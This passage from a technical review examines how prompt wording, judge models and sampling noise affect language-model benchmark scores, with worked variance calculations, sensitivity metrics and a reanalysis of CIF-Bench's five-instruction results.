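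Some average scores also change on tasks with no answer options to compare. *RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025) tested one instruction in four grammatical forms, including a command ("Solve the problem step by step") and an exclamation ("How important it is to solve the problem step by step!"). Under greedy decoding, the scores of two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, each shifted by 6.7 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Under beam search, which develops several candidate replies at once and keeps the most probable, the largest shift was 16.7 points. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these are differences of two and five problems. The instruction also requested a particular answer format, so errors in extracting the answers may have contributed to the shifts.

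Pecher and colleagues provide better evidence that the differences are not purely an artefact of scoring. Their minimal prompts left less information about the right answer in the models' hidden states, which the scoring method cannot affect. The artefact argument is most convincing for large swings in average accuracy on multiple-choice tests with log-likelihood scoring. It does not extend to every kind of prompt or explain the flips.

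### Failures that a judge can hide

The judge's prompt in the study by Hua and colleagues includes the words "only the final selected answer matters". If the instruction asks for "Option C" and the model writes three paragraphs that end by choosing C, the model gets full credit. That is appropriate if the evaluator wants to know how much science the model has learned. But if a program will read the replies and can only handle the requested form, the long reply is a real failure, and a judge's score would not show it.

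An evaluator can distinguish wrong answers from formatting failures by reporting both accuracy and the share of replies in the requested format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* similarly recommends that the scorer look for the requested format first and that the evaluator report how often it was missing.

Molfese and colleagues found that a language model used to extract answers can be too lenient in another way, sometimes assigning an answer to a reply that contradicts itself or contains no valid choice. If one instruction produces more such replies than another, this leniency makes the tested model look steadier across instructions than it is.

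### Variation that a judge can add

Judges make more mistakes on some tasks than on others. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the majority of graders was perfect on OpenbookQA and 0.98 on GPQA-Diamond, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The graders' agreement with each other on NarrativeQA was only slightly higher (0.69), so deciding whether two short phrases about a story mean the same thing seems to be difficult for people too.

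The choice of judge can also affect the spread. On ARC-Challenge, the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as judge, and the standard deviations hardly changed for six of the seven models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged its replies and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own. If the replies were the same, as greedy decoding suggests, the judge accounted for most of the larger spread.

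Then there is the wording of the judge's own instruction. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, respond directly to Hua and colleagues by asking how much prompt sensitivity the judge itself has. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two equivalent instructions. One pair asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", and both versions require a yes or no. They also repeated identical prompts, so that they could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency:

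change in agreement = (share of same verdicts across wordings) − (share of same verdicts on repeats).

When Llama-3.3-70B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99.2% of the time when the same instruction was repeated, but on only 77.2% of items when the wording changed, a drop in agreement of 22 points. Averaged over all the models used as judges, the drop was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from one company often share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by company when they calculated the uncertainty. With this grouping, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded two points, the threshold they had set for a meaningful effect.

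*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives similar evidence on a much smaller scale. Two judge prompts led to the same majority preference on eight of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten for GPT-4.1-mini. However, one prompt added step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in more than wording.

These results don't overturn Hua and colleagues' findings. None of the four *JudgeSense* tasks supplies a reference answer, and checking whether a reply says "C" requires much less interpretation than rating coherence. More importantly, a judge prompt that stays the same for all 12 templates cannot create differences between them unless it handles some forms of reply better than others. The judge prompt's wording matters more when two organisations compare scores from different judge prompts, because a gap between two models may then come partly from the judges.

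## Computing the spread across instructions for each task and model

If the scorer stays the same throughout, an evaluator can calculate how much a model's score on a task depends on the instruction. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write k instructions for the task and run the model on the same items under each one, with the same worked examples, temperature and scorer.
2. Enter the scores s(m, t, i) in a table, with a row for each combination of model and task and a column for each instruction.
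3. Calculate the variance of each row.
4. Average the variances over tasks to get one figure per model.

If s̄(m, t) is the mean of a row and Σᵢ means adding up over the k instructions, the variance in step 3 is

V(m, t) = Σᵢ (s(m, t, i) − s̄(m, t))² ÷ (k − 1).

Every instruction has to be tested on the same items, because an instruction tested on easier items would look better than it is. Mizrahi and colleagues saved money by running each instruction on 100 randomly selected items per task. The comparison is still fair if every instruction gets the same 100, though scores from fewer items are noisier.

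For four OpenAI models, they estimated average performance with a method that needed even less computation. They picked a random instruction for each item, scored the whole task, and repeated this 20 times. This estimates the average well but can't replace the table for measuring spread. Each run mixes many instructions, so the effects of good and bad ones largely cancel out, and the 20 scores vary much less than scores under single instructions would.

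### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models attempt one task under five instructions.

| Instruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A's squared distances from its mean add up to 0.001, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.00025 and a standard deviation of about 0.016. B's squared distances add up to 0.025, so its variance is 0.00625 and its standard deviation is about 0.079. B would be ten points ahead if an evaluator used only instruction 1, and A would be twelve points ahead if they used only instruction 2.

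Dividing by k − 1 is right if the instructions are a random sample of all the reasonable wordings. Each score's distance should then be measured from the mean of that larger pool, but the evaluator knows only the mean of the k scores. The sum of squared distances is smallest when measured from the scores' own mean, so dividing by k gives a variance that is too low, on average by a factor of (k − 1)/k. If an application offers only these five instructions, they are the whole population, and dividing by five gives the correct variances, 0.0002 and 0.005.

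Dividing by k − 1 instead of k, the number of instructions, raises the variance by 25% for five instructions and by 9% for twelve. Sadrieh divides by k and uses 4 to 15 templates per dataset. If those templates are a sample from a larger pool, the variance is on average 25% too low for a dataset with four templates and 7% too low for one with fifteen. Scores on datasets with few templates therefore look slightly steadier than they are.

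### Why the spread comes before the average over tasks

Suppose the evaluator also tests model A on a harder task, where it scores exactly 0.40 lower under each instruction. The standard deviation of its scores is 0.016 on each task. If the evaluator pools all ten scores, the standard deviation rises to 0.21, almost entirely because one task is harder. Pooling mixes the spread across instructions with the difference in scores between tasks.

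Averaging over tasks first causes the opposite error. Suppose B scores 0.60, 0.80, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.70 on a second task. Its average over the two tasks is 0.70 under every instruction, so the spread appears to be zero, although each task's score varies by 20 points. Instruction 2 for one task usually has nothing to do with instruction 2 for another, so the scores cancel only because of how the instructions happen to be numbered. If all the tasks share a template, as they do in MMLU, the calculation makes sense because it measures how much the overall score would change if the evaluator changed that template for every task.

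The last step is to average the spread across tasks, using either standard deviations or variances. For two tasks with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.09, the average standard deviation is 0.05, but the square root of the average variance is 0.064, because squaring gives more weight to the task with the larger spread.

*MM-InstructEval* (2024), which tests models on combinations of text and images, calculates the standard deviation across instructions for each model and dataset, as Hua and colleagues do. It also calculates the standard deviation across models for each instruction, as a measure of how stable the instruction is. This second figure is harder to interpret because it will be large whenever the models differ in ability.

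### Other summaries of the same scores

Several other measures use only the rows of the table. Here are their values for the two models, with instruction 1 taken as the benchmark's original instruction.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √V | 0.016 | 0.079 |
| Range | highest − lowest | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Relative spread | standard deviation ÷ mean | 0.023 | 0.113 |
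| Worst case | lowest | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Divergence | (original − mean) ÷ standard deviation | 0 | 1.26 |
| Maximum | highest | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Saturation | 1 − (maximum − mean) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Combined score | saturation × maximum | 0.706 | 0.720 |

The *range*, the gap between the best and worst scores, is the simplest measure to explain, and Karmakar and Chatterjee report it. But it depends on only two scores and tends to grow as an evaluator adds instructions. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations for five instructions and 3.3 for twelve, so ranges from instruction sets of different sizes are not comparable. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the standard deviation instead because the range is highly sensitive to outliers.

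One of Karmakar and Chatterjee's results is probably an outlier of this kind. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy range of 0.916. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the worst variant scored at most 0.084 on a test where guessing gets about half the answers right. With that variant, the model is more likely to have given replies the scorer could not use than to have misjudged nearly every review.

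The *relative spread*, also called the coefficient of variation, is the basis of the Sensitivity metric that Xu, Shen and Huang (2022), in *MultiInstruct*, introduced for models that handle both text and images. Their collection has 62 tasks with five expert-written instructions each. For every test task, they divide the standard deviation across instructions by the mean across instructions, then average over tasks:

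Sensitivity(m) = average over t of [SDᵢ s(m, t, i) ÷ s̄(m, t)].

The formula does not specify the divisor for the standard deviation, but it can be inferred from the results. One set of five scores had a maximum of 5.65, a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 2.48. Dividing by five would give a standard deviation of at most 2.22, so Xu and colleagues must have divided by four.

A relative measure helps when tasks use different scales. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) chose it for this reason in *One prompt is not enough*, a study of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. With about 40 prompts per task, the median relative spread was 2–6% depending on the model, but it reached 30–45% on individual tasks for one family of models. Reporting only an average or median over tasks would have hidden those cases.

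Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes small variations look large when the mean is close to zero. On one question-answering task, Xu and colleagues' untuned model averaged 0.40% with a standard deviation of 0.29 points, a relative spread of 0.73. On another task, it averaged 41.86% with a standard deviation of 10.99 points, a relative spread of only 0.26. After instruction tuning, the first task's average rose to 31.17% and its standard deviation rose more than fivefold to 1.59 points, but its relative spread fell to 0.05.

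A fall in Sensitivity can therefore come from higher scores, steadier scores, or both. When Xu and colleagues trained a model with five instructions per task instead of one, its Sensitivity fell from 24.62 to 10.45 and its overall performance rose from 42.81 to 47.82. If the rise in performance were spread evenly over the tasks, it would lower Sensitivity by only about a tenth, so most of the fall probably came from steadier scores.

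The *worst case* suits an application where users write their own instructions and the developer cannot prevent bad ones. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends it as a lower bound on performance and reports a worst result of 9.38% for Llama-2-70B-chat, 45 points below its best. That benchmark reworded individual queries rather than a shared instruction. The worst case is a lower bound only for the wordings tested, since an untested wording could score lower. A single faulty template can also determine the result.

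*Divergence*, from Mizrahi and colleagues, measures whether the benchmark's original instruction is typical of the whole set. It is the number of standard deviations between a model's score on that instruction and its average score, and they treat more than one as noticeable. B's divergence is 1.26 because its score on instruction 1, the original, is ten points above its average. If instruction 2 were the original, A's divergence would also be 1.26, although its score would be only two points above its average. Divergence can show that an original instruction is unusually favourable to a model, but not how many points it adds.

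### Why the less stable model gets the higher combined score

Mizrahi and colleagues propose different measures for different users. The *maximum* suits a developer building one fixed instruction into an application, who can choose the best instruction for each model. The developer should then check that instruction on new items, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the *average* for companies reporting on a new model. The *combined score* is for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, where the model should perform well and also be robust to different wordings.

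B has the higher combined score, 0.72 against about 0.706, even though it is much less stable. Saturation is 1 − maximum + mean, so saturation and maximum always add up to 1 + mean, which is 1.70 for both models. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is larger the closer they are to each other, and B's 0.90 and 0.80 are closer than A's 0.98 and 0.72.

The formula also implies that

combined score − mean = (1 − maximum) × (maximum − mean).

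Neither factor on the right can be negative, so the combined score is never below the mean. A model that scores 0.70 under every instruction gets a combined score of exactly 0.70, the lowest possible for a model with that average. Among models with the same maximum, the combined score does reward steadiness, because a higher average raises it. It is a reasonable way to favour models that often get close to their best, but it does not measure stability.

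### Following each item across instructions

Every measure so far is computed from average scores, so it misses changes on individual items that cancel out. Suppose model A's task has 100 items. Its five scores could come from 68 items that it always gets right, 28 that it always gets wrong, and four that change between instructions. The same scores could also occur if every item changed, with half the items right under four of the five instructions and the other half right under three. The variance is 0.00025 in both cases.

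PromptSensiScore, the measure that *ProSA* introduced and Liu and Chu also used, separates the two cases. It takes every pair of prompts for an item, finds the absolute difference between the two scores, and averages these differences over pairs and then over items. For answers marked right or wrong, this is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to different marks on the same item. An item that is right under r of k prompts contributes

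2r(k − r) ÷ (k(k − 1)).

The result is 0.02 for the steady version of model A and 0.50 for the unstable one. *ProSA* generally treats values below 0.1 as highly robust, although a model with very high average accuracy will almost always fall below 0.1 because few of its answers can change. The measure also works with a judge's quality ratings between 0 and 1.

When answers are scored right or wrong, PromptSensiScore is twice the variance of an item's scores across k instructions, calculated with a denominator of k − 1 and averaged over items. Sadrieh's per-item variance is therefore nearly the same measure on a different scale, except that it omits items the model never gets right.

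Sadrieh also shows that the range of averages cannot exceed the share of items that are right under at least one instruction minus the share that are right under all of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* calls this difference the reliability gap. The limit holds because the best instruction's score cannot be higher than the first share, and the worst instruction's score cannot be lower than the second. The range is 0.04 for both the steady and unstable versions of model A, but the gap is 0.04 for the steady version and 1 for the unstable one.

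The thesis then calculates

interaction fraction = 1 − (range of averages ÷ average range per item),

which is 0 for the steady version and 0.96 for the unstable one. A high value means that different items do best under different instructions, so no single instruction would solve the problem. In Sadrieh's experiments, the average was 54%. The average range per item grows as an evaluator adds templates, because each one is another chance for an answer to change, so fractions based on different numbers of templates need care.

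*Same Question, Different Answers* reports GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model's accuracy on the original questions was within half a point of its accuracy by majority vote over the rewordings. But the mark for the original wording differed from the majority mark on 16% of questions, and 31% of questions received at least two different marks across wordings.

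### When the answer changes but the mark does not

PromptSensiScore compares the marks given to answers, so it misses a change from one wrong answer to another. Other measures compare the answers themselves. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measures the share of prompts that produced an item's most common answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* measures the share of prompt pairs that produced the same answer.

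Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more options. If p(c) is the share of rephrasings under which the model picks option c, and there are C options, an item's *sensitivity* is

−Σ p(c) ln p(c) ÷ ln C.

It is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it picks all of them equally often. The table below applies these measures to single items with four options, where C is correct.

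| Answers under five instructions | PromptSensiScore | Most common answer | Pairs that agree | Sensitivity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, C, C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C, C, C, B, B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| C, C, C, A, B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| A, A, B, B, D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| B, B, B, B, B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the model is wrong every time, so measures based on marks show no variation even though its answer keeps changing. As the last row shows, measures based on answers have the same values for a model that always gives the same wrong answer as for one that is always right, so they need to be reported with accuracy. However, they don't require reference answers, so they are useful for unlabelled data.

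Errica and colleagues add a second measure, *consistency*, which asks whether rewording causes the same mistakes on similar items. For two items with the same correct class, it compares the shares p and q that each option received:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

Suppose that 60% of rephrasings lead to the right class on both items. Consistency is 1 if the other 40% lead to the same wrong class on both, and 0.6 if they lead to a different wrong class on each. Errica and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity with high consistency points to a problem in the prompt, while low consistency may mean that the problem is in the model. Unlike sensitivity, consistency requires labels, and both measures apply only to classification.

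In one test, Llama-3-70B sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, under 30 rephrasings of the instruction. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented. Errica and colleagues added a sentence saying that questions about dates belong to the class "Number", and correct answers on those ten rose from 152 out of 300 to 259. The instruction had left the category for dates unclear, a problem that could be found by measuring each question's sensitivity but not from the variance of average scores.

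### Changes in probability and in the text of replies

A model can also become less confident without changing its answer. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure this with the probabilities that a model assigns to its own replies. For each pair of equivalent prompts xᵢ and xⱼ, they take the reply yⱼ that the model gave to xⱼ and calculate how much its probability changes when xᵢ replaces xⱼ:

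|log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| ÷ (number of tokens in yⱼ).

The index averages over all ordered pairs of different prompts and then over items. Suppose a model answers "C" under two prompts, with probability 0.90 under one and 0.60 under the other. Its score is the same under both, but the index is |ln 0.60 − ln 0.90| ≈ 0.41. The index also works for open-ended replies of any length and does not need a reference answer.

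However, the index can rise when the format of a reply changes but the answer does not. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B had an index of 1.12 across prompt templates and 0.16 across paraphrased questions. With natural logarithms, 1.12 means that swapping templates typically changed the probability per token by a factor of about three. The replies were five tokens long, so some of that change may reflect how the model laid out its answer rather than which option it chose. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues compared 21 prompts at a time, which gives 420 ordered pairs for every item. The evaluator also needs access to the model's probabilities.

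Jang and colleagues instead compare the text of the replies. For each problem, they take the replies to four grammatical forms of an instruction and score all six pairs for similarity in sentence structure, vocabulary and the order of ideas. The average score detects changes in how a model explains itself, even when the final answer is the same. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this average had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy under greedy decoding, and Jang and colleagues suggest using it as an indicator of reliability. Task difficulty may explain much of that correlation. Gemma 3-27B's replies had a similarity of 0.74 on grade-school mathematics and 0.51 on competition problems, and easier problems would raise both accuracy and similarity even if more similar replies were no more likely to be right.

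## What happened when CIF-Bench went from one instruction to five

An evaluator who has scores under several instructions can measure their spread, or average them to get a score that depends less on any one wording. Li and colleagues averaged them in CIF-Bench, a Chinese benchmark released in February 2024. They calculated what they call the task-level score variance of 28 models, first with one instruction per task and then with five. This variance was lower with five instructions for every model, and they concluded that varied instructions make an evaluation more robust.

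### The tasks and their scores

CIF-Bench has 150 tasks, which range from detecting irony and explaining Chinese idioms to translating code. Each task has 50 public items, which come with one instruction, and 50 private items, which come with five. The five are apparently the public instruction and four paraphrases, which the researchers wrote or checked by hand. Each model therefore answers 150 × 50 × 5 = 37,500 prompts on the private items.

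A model's score on a task is an average over items and instructions:

S(m, t) = (1 ÷ |D|) Σ_d (1 ÷ |I|) Σᵢ s(m, t, i, d).

D is the set of items, I is the set of instructions, and s(m, t, i, d) is the score, from 0 to 1, for the model's reply to item d under instruction i. S(m, t) therefore equals s̄(m, t), the mean of a row in the table of scores described earlier. The overall score is the average of S over the 150 tasks. Baichuan2-13B had the highest overall score, 0.529.

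CIF-Bench uses accuracy for tasks with one correct label and F1, which penalises both missing and extra labels, for tasks with several. GPT-4 assesses the replies on both kinds of task and also grades creative writing. For the remaining tasks, a small model called BLEURT rates how close the reply is in meaning to the reference answer.

### Which variance fell

The smallest fall in variance was 0.000316, for Belle-13B, and the largest was 0.008303, for Chinese-Alpaca-13B. The median was about 0.0039. Li and colleagues report only these differences, not the variances, so readers can't tell what share of the variance disappeared. Two neighbouring entries in their table are both 0.002961, and one may be a copying error.

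The paper has no formula for the variance. The table's caption refers to the "variance of task-level scores", and elsewhere the paper uses "task-level scores" for the averages S(m, t). Li and colleagues therefore probably calculated how much each model's 150 task scores varied from task to task.

CIF-Bench can't have measured the spread across instructions, because a single instruction gives only one score per task and so no spread to reduce. It might have measured the variance of item scores within each task and averaged it over tasks, but the falls seem too small for that. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the median fall would mean that two instructions led to different marks on only about 1% of items. Even the largest fall would mean about 2%, which is implausibly steady for small models from 2023. Or it might have pooled the scores for all 750 combinations of task and instruction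 without averaging, but then there would be no reason for the variance to fall unless the single instruction was unusual.

The exact calculation remains unconfirmed. The final conference version, from June 2024, has the same table and still gives no formula. In early 2026, Li and colleagues' public repository still listed "Evaluation code and prompts" as yet to be added.

### Why averaging lowers the variance

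If the natural reading is right, a simple model predicts the fall. Suppose that a model's score on task t under instruction i has two parts:

s(t, i) = a(t) + b(t, i).

The stable part, a(t), is the average score the model would get on task t over all reasonable instructions. The other part, b(t, i), is the effect of instruction i. Let A be the variance of the stable parts across tasks and v the variance of the instruction effects. If the two parts are independent, the variance of the scores under one instruction is A + v.

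Now average over k instructions. The sum of k independent effects has variance kv, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves v/k. The variance of the task scores becomes A + v/k, so going from one instruction to five lowers it by

(A + v) − (A + v/5) = 0.8v.

A has cancelled out. No number of instructions can remove it, because it comes from real differences between tasks.

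The same division appears in generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing for separating the variation in scores by source. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides the variance due to prompt wording by the number of prompts when estimating the uncertainty of an average score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) does the same for the marks that language models give to language learners' writing.

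The variance across tasks was likely to fall even if the effects were not independent. Suppose a model scores 0.6 and 0.4 on two tasks under one instruction, and 0.4 and 0.6 under another. The variance across tasks is 0.01 under each instruction, but each task averages 0.5 over the two instructions, so the variance of the averages is 0. In general, the variance of the averages cannot exceed the mean of the variances under each instruction. It can exceed the variance under a single instruction only if that instruction gave unusually even scores across tasks.

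The drop in all 28 variances is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to language models. Averaging five scores per task would almost certainly have lowered the variance even if a random number generator had produced the scores.

### The spread that the falls imply

The formula also works backwards. If the fall is 0.8v, the typical spread across instructions, as a standard deviation, is

√v = √(fall ÷ 0.8).

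This gives 2 to 10 percentage points for the 28 models, with a median of 7. The table shows five of the models, with their overall scores on the private items.

| Model | Score, one instruction | Score, five instructions | Fall in variance | Implied spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle-13B | 0.252 | 0.264 | 0.000316 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.000978 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.001817 | 4.8 |
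| Baichuan2-13B | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.003633 | 6.7 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-13B | 0.323 | 0.334 | 0.008303 | 10.2 |

The implied spread includes more than the effect of wording. Each model answered every item five times instead of once, so averaging also reduced any random variation in its answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this variation from the differences between questions. GPT-4's marks also add noise. Its prompt includes the task instruction, so rewording the instruction for the tested model may also have changed the judge's prompt. Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate of the prompt's share of variance as an upper bound because it includes run-to-run noise, and v should be treated as an upper bound for the same reason.

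Noise alone probably can't explain the median fall, however. Item scores lie between 0 and 1, so the variance of a single item score is at most 0.25. If the noise is independent from one item to the next, the variance of an average over 50 items is at most

0.25 ÷ 50 = 0.005.

The median fall implies a v of 0.0049. Noise alone could produce that only if almost every reply were equally likely to get full marks or none. But Belle-13B's v is only 0.0004, and noise could easily account for all of it.

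The calculation also assumes that the single instruction was typical of the set, and there are signs that it wasn't. Each one-instruction score in the table is a model's published score on the public items plus the published change in its score on the private items under the same instruction. Of the 28 models, 27 scored higher with five instructions than with one, and the average gain across all 28 was 1.0 point. If the single instruction was one of the five, scores under the other four must have averaged about 1.2 points higher. Qwen-72B came first with one instruction, slightly ahead of Baichuan2-13B, but Baichuan2-13B came first by a point with five. Moving from public to private items had a much larger effect, lowering scores by 9.9 points on average, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to public items leaking into training data.

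If the original wording had lowered scores by 1.2 points on every task, going to five instructions would not have changed the variance across tasks, because all the scores would have changed by the same amount. If instead the original wording was faulty on just six tasks of average difficulty, where it lowered a model's score by 30 points, and wording made no difference on the other 144, going to five instructions would raise the overall score by 1.0 point and lower the variance by 0.0033. Both changes are close to what Li and colleagues found. From that fall in variance, the formula would give a typical spread of 6.4 points per task, although most tasks would have no spread. The published figures don't rule this out. Because all 28 models received the same instructions, a few bad ones could be responsible for much of the fall in every model.

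The estimate could be too low because it assumes independent effects. If all five instructions for a task share a quirk, its effect counts as part of the stable score, and v covers only the differences among the five. This could well happen when four of the instructions are paraphrases of the fifth. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide wording error, while paraphrases that change the scoring criteria inflate it.

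### A steadier evaluation and a steadier model

Li and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable as a claim about the evaluation. With the median v, the choice of wording contributes a standard deviation of 7.0 points to a single task's score under one instruction and 3.1 under five. An evaluator who wrote five new instructions would usually get closer to the first result than one who wrote only one.

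The benefit is much smaller for the overall score, because the effects of wording on 150 separate tasks already largely cancel. The standard deviation of the overall score due to wording is about 0.6 points with one instruction and 0.25 with five. The benefit is larger for the scores that CIF-Bench reports for 20 categories of task, some of which are small. The code category has only five tasks, and the standard deviation of its score falls from 3.1 points to 1.4.

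*Instance-level Randomization* (2025) also uses averaging to make measurements steadier and comparisons between models fairer. It changes, for each item, settings that can affect scores, runs the benchmark several times, and reports the average.

Averaging the scores from the five instructions does not change the model's replies to any of them. A person who writes one instruction and relies on the result still faces the full spread of about 7 points on a typical model, not the 3.1 points that remain in the benchmark's average.

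The variance of task-level scores also can't show which models are robust to wording. A model that averages 0.3 on every task has a variance of zero, even if it scores 0.1 on every task under one instruction and 0.5 on every task under another. The variance across tasks would also be zero under each instruction separately. Another model might score 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest under every instruction, and its variance would be 0.16 even though wording had no effect on its scores.

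Luck has a large influence on the size of the fall, so it is an unreliable guide to how sensitive a model is to wording. A model whose scores never changed with wording would have no fall, but Chinese-Alpaca-13B, which had the largest fall of the 28 models, was not necessarily the most sensitive. By chance, the single instruction may help a model on tasks where it already does well and hurt it on tasks where it does badly. This widens the differences between tasks, and averaging over five instructions then removes most of the widening. The fall is then larger than 0.8v, and with the opposite luck it is smaller.

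For a rough idea of how much this matters, suppose that a model's stable task scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. This is a guess, but Baichuan2-13B's averages for the 20 categories already have a standard deviation of 12 points, and individual tasks should vary more than categories. With the median v, the difference between a task's score under one instruction and its average under five has a standard deviation of √(0.8v) ≈ 0.062. Luck would then typically move a model's fall up or down by about

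2 × 0.20 × 0.062 ÷ √150 ≈ 0.002.

The 28 published falls have a standard deviation of 0.0022, so chance could explain nearly all the differences between them. The models shared the same instructions, though, so chance probably affected them similarly, and more of the differences could be real. Even so, the table is poor evidence that Chinese-Alpaca-13B is more sensitive to wording than Belle-13B. Belle-13B also has the second-lowest overall score, which leaves it less room to vary.

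Li and colleagues say CIF-Bench focuses on "assessing whether models can stably perform" when instructions are worded differently but mean the same thing. Their table doesn't show this stability, but it could be calculated from the underlying data. Each model has 750 scores, one for each of five instructions on 150 tasks, which would give the spread across instructions for each task. Sakai (2024) comes closer to measuring this with the Sharpe score, a metric for English and Japanese tasks that accounts for the variance between instruction templates.

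## Separating wording from question difficulty and chance

The 750 scores behind each CIF-Bench result also reflect random variation in the model's answers, so even they would not isolate the effect of wording. An evaluator who wants to know how much of a gap in scores comes from wording has to measure the other causes too.

### What moves a score

Five things can change a model's score on a task.

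| Cause | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | The test happens to contain unusually hard anatomy questions | More items |
| Wording that affects all items alike | One instruction lowers the chance of success by two points on every item | More instructions |
| Wording that affects items differently | An instruction helps with one question and hurts with another | More items or more instructions |
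| Sampling noise | The model answers the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time | More items, instructions or repeats |
| Scorer | A rule rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form | A better scorer, or several |

If the scorer stays fixed, a simple model covers the other four. Let y(d, i, r) be the mark that item d gets under instruction i on run r:

y(d, i, r) = μ + a(d) + w(i) + c(d, i) + e(d, i, r).

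Here μ is the average mark, a(d) is how much easier or harder item d is than the average item, and w(i) is the effect of instruction i on all items alike. The term c(d, i) is the *interaction*, the extra effect of instruction i on item d in particular, and e is chance. Let D, W, C and E be the variances of these four parts. If the parts are independent and the evaluator averages over n items, k instructions and R runs of each prompt, the variance of the score is

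D/n + W/k + C/(nk) + E/(nkR).

The second term shrinks as k grows, just as the wording effect did in CIF-Bench. We can compare the terms using invented values of 0.12 for D, 0.0004 for W, 0.03 for C and 0.04 for E.

| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Share of variance from W |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one instruction, one run | 4.8 | 17% |
| 100 items, one instruction, five runs | 4.4 | 20% |
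| 100 items, five instructions, one run each | 3.8 | 6% |
| 1,000 items, one instruction, one run | 2.4 | 68% |

The second and third designs both need 500 replies, but using five instructions reduces uncertainty more because each instruction adds new chance variation as well as a new wording. With 1,000 items, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single instruction's effect on the whole task, which more items would not reduce.

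### Two instructions on the same items

*Crossing* items with instructions means running every instruction on every item, which takes item difficulty out of the comparison.

Suppose a model attempts 100 items under instructions A and B. It gets 62 right under both, 26 wrong under both, eight right only under A and four right only under B. The scores are 70% and 66%. To find the uncertainty of the four-point gap, give each item +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is

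(8 + 4) ÷ 100 − 0.04² = 0.1184,

and the *standard error* of the gap, the typical error from having only 100 items, is √(0.1184 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points. If the evaluator had used a different set of 100 items for each instruction, the standard error would have been √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.066, nearly twice as large.

Even with shared items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the evaluator can't conclude that A is the better instruction. If the same share of marks changed between instructions, the evaluator would need about 300 items for a four-point gap to equal two standard errors. The standard error measures how much the gap would be expected to vary across other samples of similar items. Someone who cares only about these 100 items, and whose model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, can treat the gap as exactly four points.

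Romanou and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Out of 83,870 questions, the model got 3,413 right only with the prompt and 1,454 right only without it. The same formula gives a gap of 2.3 points with a standard error of 0.08. This standard error is somewhat too small, because the total appears to include each question in its original form and three altered ones, and the model's results on those four versions are not independent. But even if every group of four counted as a single question, the standard error would only double, and the gap would still be clear.

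### Repeating the same prompt

Paired counts control for item difficulty but not for chance. If a model has a 90% chance of success on every item under both instructions, single runs of A and B will give different marks on about 18% of items (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the wording has no effect. The 12 changed marks in the example could therefore all be due to chance.

Running instruction A a second time shows whether the differences between A and B could be due to chance. If A's two runs differ on 10 items and A differs from B on 12, wording adds little. If A's two runs never differ, wording probably accounts for all 12.

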